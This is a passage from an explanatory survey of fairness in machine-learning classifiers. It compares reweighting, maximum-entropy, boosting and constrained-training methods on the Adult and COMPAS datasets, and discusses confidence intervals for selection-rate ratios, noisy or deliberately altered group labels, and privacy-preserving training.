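Suppose every applicant the firm accepted had a reference and nobody else did. Reweighting changes how common each kind of record is so that men and women have equal selection rates, but the rule "accept everyone with a reference" is still perfectly accurate, and the classifier still learns it. The rule's statistical rate on the reweighted data is 1. When the firm applies the rule to its actual applicants, it accepts 20% of the men and 16% of the women, so the statistical rate is 0.8, as it was before the correction.

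*DECAF* (2021) makes fairness on real data an explicit requirement for synthetic data. Its method generates records using knowledge of which attributes cause which others, and it gives guarantees for models later applied in other settings. The developer must know this causal structure in advance, which the maximum-entropy and boosting methods do not require.

Soen and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no general-purpose fair representation of data, apart from trivial ones, stays fair under every possible change in the distribution, such as a difference between training data and real applicants. Soen and colleagues consider this result pessimistic because some changes do little harm, but they still advise developers to watch for a loss of fairness. Developers can do this by measuring the classifier's statistical rate on uncorrected records.

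## Experiments on changing one rate and watching the other

Several research teams have corrected one or both rates in a dataset, then measured the effect on classifiers trained on it. Most used the same two public datasets.

### The Adult and COMPAS datasets

The Adult census dataset dates from 1994 and labels 48,842 people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*, a 2025 conference paper by Scarone, Viola and colleagues, gives counts for a commonly used portion of 32,561 records.

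| | Over $50,000 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,662 | 21,790 | 30.6% |
| Women | 1,179 | 10,771 | 10.9% |

The representation rate is 0.49 and the statistical rate for high income is 0.36. High earners make up 24% of the people, so a classifier that predicts low income for everyone is right 76% of the time.

The COMPAS dataset contains records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. Journalists at ProPublica compiled it to examine a risk-scoring program of the same name. Researchers often use a reduced version with 5,278 defendants, which gives each person's sex, race, age, prior offenses, degree of charge and re-arrest label. It has about four men for every woman.

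### Correcting one rate at a time

In their 2020 experiments, Celis and colleagues compared the maximum-entropy method with methods that correct only one rate. For each method they followed the procedure described earlier, training a classifier on corrected records and testing it on uncorrected ones. The classifier was a decision tree, which asks a series of simple questions about each person. They repeated this 100 times for each of the five possible test sets and averaged the 500 results. These are the averages for Adult, with sex as the protected attribute:

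| Training data | Representation rate | Data's statistical rate | Classifier's statistical rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Reweighted for representation only | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Reweighted for parity only | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Method of Calmon and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy, reweighted averages | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
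| Maximum entropy, original averages | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Reweighting the data for representation alone did not change the statistical rate of the data or of the classifier. Copying every woman's record at the firm likewise left the data's statistical rate unchanged.

The parity-only method, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, gives a record from group *s* with outcome *y* the weight

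$$\frac{p(s)\,p(y)}{p(s,y)} .$$

After weighting, the joint probability of *s* and *y* is *p*(*s*)*p*(*y*), so each group keeps its share of the pool and every group has the same probability of each outcome. At the firm, an accepted woman would get a weight of 1.2 and an accepted man 0.96. The statistical rate would rise to 1 and the representation rate would stay at 0.25. The method had the same effect on Adult, apart from small sampling errors.

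Calmon and colleagues' method left women at a third of the data, but it produced the classifiers with the highest statistical rate in the table. On the Adult dataset, equal group sizes were neither sufficient nor necessary for men and women to receive positive predictions at similar rates.

A classifier that predicted low income for everybody would be 76% accurate. Trees trained on the original data beat that by about four percentage points, and trees trained on the maximum-entropy data by one point at most, so the loss of accuracy looks larger than Celis and colleagues suggest when they call it minimal. Some loss is unavoidable, because the test records are uncorrected and their labels have a statistical rate of 0.36. Even a classifier with access to every label would have to misclassify about 6.5% of people to reach parity.

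The reduced COMPAS data showed the same pattern by sex. Reweighting for representation raised the representation rate from 0.24 to 0.98 but left the data's statistical rate at 0.73. Reweighting for parity raised the statistical rate to 0.98 but didn't change the representation rate. The maximum-entropy method with reweighted averages raised both to 0.98. It also raised the classifier's statistical rate from 0.72 to 0.95, while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.64. The data's statistical rate again exceeded the guarantee of Theorem 4.5, though by much less than on Adult.

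Predictions were harder to balance between men and women on a larger version of COMPAS with 19 attributes. The same method again gave the data a statistical rate of 0.98 by sex, but the classifier reached only 0.88. With parity-only reweighting, the data had a rate of 0.99 and the classifier 0.79. This is likely because some of the extra attributes are related to sex, so a tree can treat men and women differently without using sex itself.

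### The boosting experiments

In a 2020 preprint, Soen and colleagues tested a version of their boosting method that controls only the representation rate. On the Adult dataset, every setting raised that rate from 0.50 to between 0.94 and 1.00, while the statistical rate barely changed, going from 0.36 to between 0.37 and 0.38. The boosted distributions were also much closer to the original data than the maximum-entropy ones, with a KL divergence of about 0.09 on held-out records, compared with 0.48 and 0.90. Boosting has an advantage in this comparison because it doesn't try to correct unequal outcomes, so it has less to change.

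For COMPAS by race, the preprint gives a statistical rate of 0.747 in the raw data but 0.536 in the starting distribution, in which Soen and colleagues had only made the groups equal in size. This drop is hard to explain, because balancing group sizes cannot change the probability of an outcome within a group, so the rate should have stayed near 0.747. In the corresponding test by Celis and colleagues, reweighting by race for representation alone left a rate of 0.76 unchanged. The preprint's figure varied a lot between test sets, with a standard deviation of 0.13, but its 2023 successor gives a standard deviation of only 0.013 for the raw data, so ordinary sampling error is an unlikely cause. The drop may come from a calculation error, and it is not reliable evidence that balancing groups makes outcomes less equal.

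In their 2023 experiments, Soen and colleagues targeted a statistical rate of at least 0.8. The next table gives their results for the Adult dataset, grouped by sex, after 32 rounds of boosting. Both boosting rows use the faster-shrinking steps. Equal opportunity is the lower of the two groups' true positive rates divided by the higher.

| Training data | Representation rate | Data's statistical rate | Classifier's statistical rate | Equal opportunity | Accuracy |
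|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 80.3% |
| Boosting from a statistical rate of 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 78.5% |
| Boosting from a statistical rate of 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 78.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 77.3% |

The data now easily met the 0.8 minimum, but classifiers trained on it often did not. Only one of the four boosting settings tested on Adult gave a classifier with a statistical rate above 0.8, while all four did on COMPAS by race, with rates between 0.87 and 0.96. A developer who needs a statistical rate of 0.8 in the predictions would therefore have to require a higher representation rate in the data, and how much higher evidently depends on the dataset. Soen and colleagues also warn that, on some data, their method can produce a classifier with a very poor statistical rate.

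The comparison included TabFairGAN, which trains a neural network to generate artificial records, with a separate training phase for fairness. On the Adult dataset, it raised the data's statistical rate to 0.86 but left the representation rate near 0.5. It improved neither rate on the much smaller COMPAS dataset.

### Adding and deleting real records

Reweighting can change one rate and hold the other fixed because it can assign any weight to each combination of group and outcome. An organization that works only with real records has fewer options. Scarone and colleagues imagine a bank that wants to use Adult to develop a loan model and will not alter anyone's sex or income. The bank can add real records from other sources or delete existing ones.

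The bank would have to add 3,045 high-earning women to raise the share of high earners among women to the men's 30.6%, or delete 4,803 high-earning men to lower the men's share to the women's 10.9%. Either change raises the statistical rate to 1 and the representation rate from 0.49 to 0.63. The representation rate ends up the same either way because neither change affects the 9,592 women and 15,128 men with low incomes. When the same share of each group has low income, the ratio of group sizes equals the ratio of low earners, which is 0.63.

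In the example, the bank can find at most 3,000 high-earning women, slightly fewer than it needs. Scarone and colleagues show that if the bank also adds 4,500 low-earning men, it needs only 2,077 high-earning women. The statistical rate again reaches 1, but the data now contain 12,848 women and 26,290 men, so the representation rate is still 0.49.

### When more balanced data did not help

In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024) tested six datasets and found that more representative data rarely gave fairer classifiers, although researchers had often assumed it would. They call data representative when each group's share is close to a chosen target, which is the same as a high representation rate only when the target is equal shares.

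In an experiment on the Adult dataset, researchers varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, keeping the number of records fixed. The share made little difference to how well the classifier performed for each group, except near the two extremes. More complex models, with more and deeper decision trees, narrowed the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, whatever each group's share of the training data.

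Borza and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which the labels of some groups are noisier, and so harder to learn, than those of others. If group *g* has *n*_g records and noise σ_g, the expected difference between the two groups' error rates is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\left(\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n_0}}-\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right),$$

which is zero when *n*₀/*n*₁ = σ₀²/σ₁². If one group's labels are twice as noisy, a developer needs four times as many records from it. Equal numbers are the right choice only when the noise is equal.

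These experiments compare true positive rates, true negative rates and how well the classifier ranks people in each group. They don't compare selection rates, so they provide no direct evidence about the statistical rate. But they give some reason to doubt that equal group sizes would make a classifier equally accurate for everyone.

*CLIP the Bias* tested balancing on a far larger scale. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with captions, on a billion image-text pairs each. Their algorithm balanced how often men and women appeared in the data and removed the link between gender and occupation. They measured representation bias by checking whether a trained model favored "man" or "woman" as a description of images chosen without regard to gender, and association bias by comparing how strongly it linked each occupation to pictures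 of men and of women.

Balancing the training data reduced both biases, but at different speeds. A model's preference for "man" or "woman" depended mostly on the data it was trained on last, even when that was only the final 10% of training. Its links between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total time it trained on balanced data, regardless of the order. A developer can thus correct the first bias in a finished model with a little more training on balanced data, while correcting the second requires balanced data for much of the training.

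A model might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers tried removing the link between gender and a list of related items, such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the bias in representation but made the bias in occupations worse, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the constraints. *CLIP the Bias* concludes that balancing data helps but is not enough to ensure fair behavior in later uses.

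### Weights chosen by their effect on predictions

The methods so far adjust the data to meet a target, but this doesn't guarantee that the classifier's predictions will meet it. Another approach is to train a classifier with each of many sets of weights and keep the sets that produce the best predictions. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with the Kamiran–Calders weights and with equal weights on eleven datasets. Nine were public benchmarks, including COMPAS, and two came from a Los Angeles hospital that screened new mothers for depression.

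Their search uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2. Each set has one weight for every combination of group and outcome, so a single two-valued attribute requires four weights. The algorithm uses each set to train a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and scores the forest's predictions for both performance and fairness. It then combines and randomly alters the better sets, and repeats this for 50 generations. Nothing in the search requires the weighted data to have a high representation rate or a high statistical rate.

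For each method, Saini and colleagues trained 1,000 forests and kept those that no other forest beat on both scores. They summarized these forests in one number, which is higher when the forests offer better trade-offs between the two scores. When the scores were accuracy and the gap in selection rates, the evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives on ten of the eleven datasets. When the fairness score was based on false negatives, they did significantly better on only two. When performance was measured by how well the forest ranks people instead of by accuracy, they did significantly better on seven datasets with the selection-rate gap and on five with the false-negative score.

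The Kamiran–Calders weights did not differ significantly from equal weights on either fairness score, although in the 2020 experiments the same weights raised the classifier's statistical rate on Adult from 0.36 to 0.85. The two studies made different comparisons. The 2020 figure is an average over classifiers, while Saini and colleagues compared the best compromises among 1,000 forests, which already differed through random variation in training even with equal weights. Their datasets were also small, with at most 6,172 records in the public ones, and did not include Adult.

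The same design probably makes the evolved weights look better than they are. Saini and colleagues chose the best compromises by their scores on the test records, which a developer would not have when choosing a model. A search that produces a wide variety of forests has more chances to do well in such a selection. Some of those forests may also be useless in practice. If the weights for positive records are close to 0, the forest may reject nearly everybody, which makes the gap in selection rates very small.

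Saini and colleagues illustrate this danger with an example of six people. A classifier first accepts neither of the two people in group A and three of the four in group B. After reweighting, it accepts nobody in group A and one person in group B. Accuracy stays at 67%. The classifier looks fairer because the gap in selection rates falls from 75 points to 25, but nobody in group A has gained anything and two people in group B, one of them qualified, have lost their acceptances. The statistical rate is 0 both before and after. The ratio is the better measure here because it does not improve when one group loses acceptances while the other still has none.

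### Balancing weights during training

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, rebalance the data repeatedly while a classifier is learning. Their method, FairProj, builds on AdaBoost, a standard boosting method that in each round gives more weight to the records that earlier classifiers got wrong. Before each round, FairProj changes these weights as little as needed to meet a balance condition.

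The paper calls one such condition a surrogate for demographic parity. It requires the total weights of the two groups to differ by at most a small number ε, regardless of their labels. The representation rate of the weighted data must therefore be at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), or 0.82 when ε is 0.1. The condition does not limit the statistical rate of the data or the classifier. In the experiments, lowering ε could reduce the gap in selection rates on Adult and on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, but large reductions needed a very small ε. Kamiran–Calders weights, which take the labels into account, often performed as well.

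The main experiments instead used a condition for equal opportunity, which balances the groups' total weights among positive records only. This resembles the representation rate within the true positives, which the corrected Lemma 7 requires. The table gives accuracy and the gap between the groups' true positive rates in percentage points, averaged over ten random splits of the data. The groups are defined by sex in Adult and German Credit and by race in COMPAS.

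| Method | Adult: accuracy | Gap | German: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 85.4% | 18.5 | 74.5% | 9.7 | 66.9% | 18.8 |
| Kamiran–Calders weights | 85.3% | 11.5 | 74.9% | 5.7 | 66.2% | 17.9 |
| FairProj, ε = 0.25 | 81.1% | 4.3 | 73.3% | 4.6 | 66.9% | 18.8 |
| FairProj, ε = 0.10 | 80.4% | 2.9 | 73.5% | 6.3 | 66.0% | 16.9 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 76.1% | 0.0 | 70.0% | 0.0 | 58.6% | 5.0 |

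On Adult, FairProj removed most of the gap but lowered accuracy by four to five points. On COMPAS, the looser limit changed nothing because the weights already met it, and the tighter one helped only slightly. Asiaee and Aryan suggest that COMPAS has more even groups and base rates, and that the attributes that predict re-arrest may be more closely tied to race.

FairProj also stops when a new simple classifier is no better than chance on AdaBoost's own weights. On Adult this happened after 10 rounds at the looser limit and about 5 at the tighter one, while plain AdaBoost ran for 100. The gap may therefore be smaller partly because the model is cruder. Comparing FairProj with AdaBoost stopped after the same number of rounds would separate the two effects.

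The method in the last row of the table, which constrains the predictions directly, gets perfect scores on Adult and German Credit. It seems to have done so by giving everybody the same prediction, which makes any two groups' true positive rates equal. Its accuracy on Adult, 76.1%, is what a classifier gets by predicting low income for everybody. On German Credit, predicting that everybody is a good risk would be right for 70% of applicants. On both datasets, the accuracy and the gap were the same across all ten splits.

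Asiaee and Aryan state that balanced training weights do not guarantee a fair classifier. They prove a bound on training error, which applies when each simple classifier's advantage over chance is larger than a penalty for changing the weights. In the Adult run they examine in detail, the advantage averaged 0.133 and the penalty 0.326, so the condition did not hold. As with Theorem 4.5 on the same dataset, the method performed better than its theory guaranteed.

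### From benchmarks to deployed systems

The label in the Adult dataset records people's income in the 1990s, not the outcome of an application, so a statistical rate of 0.95 means that a classifier predicts high income about equally often for men and women. An employer or bank that used the classifier might still treat them unequally, depending on what it did with the predictions. The COMPAS dataset covers real defendants, but its label records who was re-arrested, which depends on policing as well as behavior. The experiments also measure only the predictions, not the decisions judges make after seeing a risk score.

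Most of these studies also test on a random part of the same dataset, so the test records have the same mix of groups, the same attributes and the same kind of label as the training records had before correction. A deployed system may not have this match, because it receives new people and its own decisions can influence who applies next.

The way an organization collects its data can also change the results. Borza and colleagues built training sets from intensive-care records in two ways, by drawing patients at random and by choosing which hospitals to sample. When they drew patients at random, raising a group's share of the data helped that group or did not harm it. When they chose among hospitals, raising a group's share beyond its share of the test data made the classifier worse for all groups, both for ethnicity and for gender. A hospital network that recruits patients site by site could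 therefore get the opposite of the result it saw in a random-split experiment.

A firm deploys one classifier, not 500, so variation around the average also matters. Celis and colleagues found that on the larger COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, parity-only reweighting gave classifiers an average statistical rate of 0.85. The standard deviation between test sets was 0.11, so a single classifier could easily fall below 0.8. The classifiers' accuracy averaged only 41%.

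## Measuring the rates with small groups or unreliable group labels

A firm that measures a statistical rate of 0.8 on one year's applicants may get a different figure the next year, even if it makes decisions the same way. The figure tends to vary more when a group contains fewer people. A low representation rate therefore limits how precisely anyone can know the true statistical rate, although it doesn't limit the true rate itself.

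### The standard error of a ratio

Treat the firm's 1,000 applicants as a sample from a longer stream of people, whom it accepts with a probability that depends on their group. (If the question is only what happened to these 1,000 people, the statistical rate is exactly 0.8 and there is no sampling error.) A selection rate *q* measured on *n* people has variance *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*. A small change in *q* changes its logarithm by that change divided by *q*, so the logarithm has a variance of about (1 − *q*)/(*nq*). The two groups are independent, so their variances add. If the firm accepts *a*₁ of *n*₁ women and *a*₂ of *n*₂ men, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

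$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac1{a_1}-\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{a_2}-\frac1{n_2}} .$$

An analyst gets a 95% confidence interval by dividing and multiplying the measured ratio by *e*^(1.96 SE). *Quantifying Treatment Effects* (Boughdiri, Josse and Scornet, 2024) traces this interval to a 1978 paper by Katz and colleagues. In an example from *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (2022), rates of 60 in 100 and 40 in 100 give a ratio of 1.5, a standard error of 0.147, and an interval from 1.12 to 2.00.

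The next table applies the formula to three pools of 1,000 applicants. In each, the firm accepts 16% of women and 20% of men.

| Women and men | Representation rate | Accepted women and men | Standard error | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 1 | 80 and 100 | 0.136 | 0.61 to 1.04 |
| 200 and 800 | 0.25 | 32 and 160 | 0.177 | 0.57 to 1.13 |
| 50 and 950 | 0.05 | 8 and 190 | 0.330 | 0.42 to 1.53 |

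The ratio here is always the women's rate divided by the men's, so a value above 1 means that men are disadvantaged. Every interval includes 1, so none rules out equal treatment. Even if the firm accepted only 5 of the 50 women in the last pool, half the men's rate, the interval would still extend to 1.16.

If women are the smaller group, the formula can also be written with the representation rate ρ and the pool size *N*:

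$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{1+\rho}{N}\left(\frac1\rho\cdot\frac{1-q_1}{q_1}+\frac{1-q_2}{q_2}\right).$$

When ρ is small, the first term dominates, and recruiting more men barely narrows the interval. Adding a million men to the last pool would narrow its interval only to between 0.42 and 1.51. At these selection rates, the firm would need about 1,430 applicants to rule out a ratio of 1 if half were women, but about 8,430 if only 5% were women.

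Sampling error also lowers the measured statistical rate, because the rate can't exceed 1 and any chance difference between equally treated groups reduces it. Suppose the firm accepts each person with a probability of 20%. The measured rate will fall below 0.8 about 8% of the time in the balanced pool and about 44% of the time in the pool with 50 women. The two rates are independent in a population, but in samples a low representation rate tends to come with a low measured statistical rate.

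### What a small group can prove

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, argue for reporting intervals instead of single values. For the Adult data by sex, they get a ratio of 0.36 with an interval of 0.34 to 0.39, well below 0.8. For German Credit by origin, the ratio is 0.77 but the interval is 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ratio could be on either side of 0.8. Their interval is symmetric around the ratio, so in the pool with 50 women it would be 0.28 to 1.32 instead of 0.42 to 1.53. The two methods agree in large samples, but eight accepted women are too few to trust either approximation.

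Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use a large-sample formula only if all four combinations of group and decision contain at least 30 people. The firm's table, with 32 accepted women, just qualifies. For smaller groups, they start from a prior that gives all possible probabilities equal weight, update it with the counts, and simulate the range of plausible gaps in selection rates. This works even when a group has no acceptances, which makes the logarithm of the ratio undefined.

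Some groups are too small for an auditor to detect a disadvantage statistically. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a classifier rejects 90% of people, rejecting every member of a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 members. A fair process would reject 35 people in a row about 2.5% of the time. Groups this small are common once an auditor combines attributes such as race, sex and age.

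The choice of test determines who benefits from the uncertainty. Ferrara and colleagues presume equal treatment and look for evidence against it, so an employer with few female applicants will usually pass. The same employer will usually fail the test used by Besse and colleagues, who presume that the ratio is at or below the limit and look for evidence that it is higher. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) objects to testing for exact equality and instead tests whether a disparity exceeds an allowed amount. That is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it doesn't add information to a sample of 50 applicants.

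A sampling interval can also identify verdicts that might change for trivial reasons. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the test records and decision thresholds fixed and changed how computers carried out a model's arithmetic. In an analysis they added after seeing results, low-precision settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose sampling interval contained the limit, and none of the other 43. One language model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its gap between the sexes fell from 5.7 percentage points to 4.2, below the limit of 5. No verdict under the four-fifths rule changed.

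### Training a classifier to meet a minimum rate

The sampling problem gets worse when a developer uses the measured rate to choose a classifier. The developer usually looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss (a penalty for wrong predictions) on the training records, among those with a statistical rate of at least τ. Nobody knows the true selection rates, so the developer substitutes the share of each group that the classifier accepts in the training data. These shares are also hard to use in training, because a tiny adjustment to a classifier usually changes no decisions, so the algorithm can't tell from them which adjustments would help. Many methods therefore add up predicted probabilities instead of counting acceptances, but the two totals can differ. If five women each have a predicted probability of 0.4, they add two acceptances to the sum, although a classifier with a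 threshold of 0.5 rejects all five.

A standard way to enforce the constraint is to add a penalty to the loss and increase it while the classifier violates the constraint. Celis and Keswani add a second model that predicts people's sex from the classifier's output, and they train the classifier to make those predictions inaccurate. They keep the most accurate version of the classifier from training whose statistical rate on the training data is at least τ.

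A classifier that meets the minimum on training data may miss it on new applicants. Suppose the training data contain only ten women and the classifier accepts 20% of men. It reaches a statistical rate of at least 0.8 only if it accepts exactly two of the women. A flexible classifier can easily do this by relying on some quirk that has no bearing on the next ten women. The guarantees below therefore require more data for more flexible families of classifiers, with flexibility measured by a number called the VC dimension.

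### Randomly wrong group labels

The discussion so far assumes that records show everyone's group correctly. In practice, people misreport their group, clerks mistype it, and lenders who are not allowed to ask about race sometimes estimate it from surnames and addresses. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* assumes that each person's label is wrong at random, with a known probability that depends only on their true group.

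Suppose the firm's files list 30% of women as men and 10% of men as women, the error rates used in the paper's tests with two groups. On average, the files will show 220 women, 38.4 of them accepted, and 780 men, 153.6 of them accepted. The selection rates then appear to be 17.5% and 19.7%, and the statistical rate 0.89 instead of 0.8. Because each recorded group mixes the true groups, its selection rate is an average of theirs, so random errors of this kind make a disparity look smaller on average, never larger.

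With known error rates, the analyst can undo the mixing. Let *η*₁ be the probability that the files list a woman as a man, *η*₂ the probability of the opposite error, and *Â*₁ and *Â*₂ the recorded numbers of accepted women and men. The estimated true number of accepted women is

$$\frac{(1-\eta_2)\hat A_1-\eta_2\hat A_2}{1-\eta_1-\eta_2}=\frac{0.9\times38.4-0.1\times153.6}{0.6}=32 .$$

The same formula turns the 220 recorded women back into 200, which restores the selection rate of 16%.

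The correction removes the bias but magnifies chance errors, because it divides by 0.6. If five fewer accepted people than expected are listed as women, and five more as men, the corrected statistical rate drops from 0.8 to 0.59. A shift of five would not be unusual, since the number of accepted people listed as women has a standard deviation of about 4.6. If each error rate were 45%, the formula would divide by 0.1.

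The paper's method trains a classifier with a minimum of τ − δ for the corrected statistical rate, where δ is a small allowance for error. It also assumes that, under the best classifier that truly meets the minimum τ, each group's accepted members make up at least a share λ of the whole dataset. If a group is 20% of the data and the classifier accepts half of it, λ can be at most 0.1. At the firm, where accepted women are 3.2% of the pool, λ can be at most 0.032. A representation rate of 0.25 between two groups caps λ at 0.2, even if everyone in the smaller group is accepted, because that group is only 20% of the data.

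Under this assumption, the trained classifier very probably has a loss no higher than that of the best fair classifier and a true statistical rate of at least τ − 3δ. If the developer's estimates of the error rates are slightly off, the guarantee weakens in proportion. The chance of failure shrinks as λ²δ²*n* grows, where *n* is the number of records, so halving λ requires roughly four times as much data. The constants are so loose that with λ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the error rates above, the theorem gives no assurance below about 65 billion records, even for the least flexible classifiers. The theorem is useful for showing how the requirements grow, but a developer has to rely on tests to measure actual performance.

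The paper's tests gave these averages over 50 runs. The constrained methods aimed at a statistical rate of 0.9.

| Method | Adult, sex: accuracy | Statistical rate | COMPAS, sex: accuracy | Statistical rate | COMPAS, race: accuracy | Statistical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Constraint on recorded groups | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
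| Constraint on corrected rates | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

On Adult, the correction raised the statistical rate by 0.17 without reducing accuracy, but results varied widely between runs. The paper gives a "standard error" of 0.15 for the rate of 0.85. This must be the standard deviation of single runs, because a rate between 0 and 1 can't vary enough for the average of 50 runs to be that uncertain. Many individual classifiers would therefore have fallen short of 0.8. The paper also describes measuring fairness on test records with noisy group labels, which would make every classifier look fairer. But the figures for unconstrained classifiers are close to those from tests with accurate labels, so this probably did not distort the table.

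A more recent test suggests that wrong labels do more harm than missing ones. *FairSplit* (2026) presents a training method that needs group labels but does not correct for errors in them. On a task using CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, ordinary training left a gap of 52.8 percentage points between the groups' selection rates. The researchers then damaged the labels in two ways:

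| Share of labels affected | Gap with wrong labels | Gap with missing labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 21.8 |
| 30% | 53.1 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 54.0 | 36.7 |

The method still removed almost half the gap when 30% of labels were missing, but it did not reduce the gap when 30% were wrong. Wrong labels do more harm because they mix the groups, while missing labels only make the sample smaller. A developer who doubts some labels and can't estimate how often they are wrong may do better to delete them.

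### Deliberately altered labels

Label errors that depend on the outcome can distort the measured rates far more than random ones. If somebody relabels eight of the firm's accepted men as women, the files will list 40 of 208 women as accepted and 152 of 792 men. Both rates are 19.2%, so changing fewer than 1% of the labels hides the whole disparity. Hiding it in the pool of 500 women and 500 men would take 12 changes. In the pool with 50 women, two changes would raise the apparent statistical rate from 0.8 to 0.97.

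Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, study the worst case, in which an adversary sees all the training records, knows which algorithm the developer will use, and can change the group labels of any records it chooses, up to a share η of the total. The model covers deliberate fraud and accidental errors that follow a harmful pattern, such as software that misjudges race more often for successful applicants.

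Their method loosens the required statistical rate slightly, so that the best fair classifier still qualifies on the altered data. It also rejects any classifier whose accepted members of some group make up less than about λ − η of the records. This excludes classifiers whose apparent fairness depends on a handful of people. With enough data, and η below λ/2, the resulting classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most about 2η, and its true statistical rate is at least about

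$$\tau-\frac{8\eta\tau}{\lambda-2\eta} .$$

For τ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, altering one label in 1,000 lowers the guaranteed rate to 0.73. The guaranteed rate falls to zero when η, the share of labels altered, reaches a tenth of λ. At the firm, where λ = 0.032, altering about three labels in 1,000 is enough to reduce it to zero.

Celis and colleagues also prove that some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. Without a positive minimum for λ, no algorithm can guarantee both reasonable accuracy and reasonable fairness, however few labels the adversary may change. For τ = 0.8, no algorithm can then guarantee both a statistical rate above 0.5 and an error rate less than 50 percentage points above the best possible. The result applies to all but very simple families of classifiers, so it covers decision trees.

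The proof constructs several populations that differ only in a rare combination of group and other attributes. The adversary can make data from one population look like data from another by relabeling the few people with that combination. The developer can't tell which population the data came from, and no single classifier is both accurate and fair in all of them. More data doesn't help, because the adversary can alter the same share of a larger dataset.

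When λ is below 1/8, any algorithm that loses less than about η/(20λ) of the statistical rate must have an error rate at least five percentage points above the best possible, even if λ is known. The guarantee and this limit both grow with η/λ, so Celis and colleagues call the guarantee optimal up to a constant factor. But for small η and τ = 1, the guarantee allows a loss 160 times the limit, so a much better method may still exist.

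In a test on 1,000 artificial records, an adversary changed 5% of the labels. The earlier method for random errors kept a statistical rate of about 0.80, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 80%. The new method kept the same statistical rate with an accuracy of 99.9%. On COMPAS by gender, with 3.5% of labels changed, the new method reached statistical rates of 0.92 and 0.91 against two adversaries, compared with 0.80 for an unconstrained classifier. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to about 0.60. Women are only about a fifth of the COMPAS data, so λ is at most about 0.2 and the guarantee is zero at that level of tampering. Celis and colleagues also acknowledge that the adversaries were not the worst possible.

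### Private group data

An organization with accurate group labels may deliberately make them less accurate to protect privacy. The standard approach is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any published result. A smaller value of the parameter ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

The amount of noise added to a count doesn't depend on the count's size. Suppose the firm publishes how many women and men it accepted, adding Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, which has a standard deviation of about 14. If the group sizes are public, the noise shifts the men's selection rate by about 1.8 percentage points and the women's by about 7. If the pool had only 50 women, the noise would shift their rate by about 28 points, which is more than the rate itself.

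In *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025) use such counts in training. At each step, their method takes a random batch of records, adds up the classifier's predicted probabilities for every combination of group and predicted class, and adds the same amount of noise to each total. It uses the same noisy totals to check the fairness constraint and to decide how to adjust the classifier, so the totals add to the privacy loss only once. The constraint limits the difference between each group's selection rate and everyone else's, not the ratio.

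Yaghini and colleagues prove a bound on how close training comes to a point where no small adjustment would improve the classifier. The bound depends on *n*, the number of people in the smallest group, through terms that shrink only as (*n*ε)^(−1/3) and (*n*ε)^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound could therefore take up to 16 times as many people in that group. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) presents another private training method and proves a limit on the gap in selection rates that depends on the smallest group's share of the population.

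The experimental results look better than these bounds might suggest. On CelebA, Yaghini and colleagues trained a neural network with ε = 1 that was 90% accurate and had a gap of 10 percentage points, compared with 95% accuracy without privacy. With simpler classifiers, the private version sometimes almost matched the ordinary one. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that privacy and fairness may conflict less than researchers had thought, but they attribute the closest matches to large datasets and simple models that needed few training steps. An employer with 50 female applicants has too little data to offset the noise, and its estimate of the statistical rate is already imprecise, as the wide interval for its pool showed.

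## The two rates in hiring audits and discrimination law

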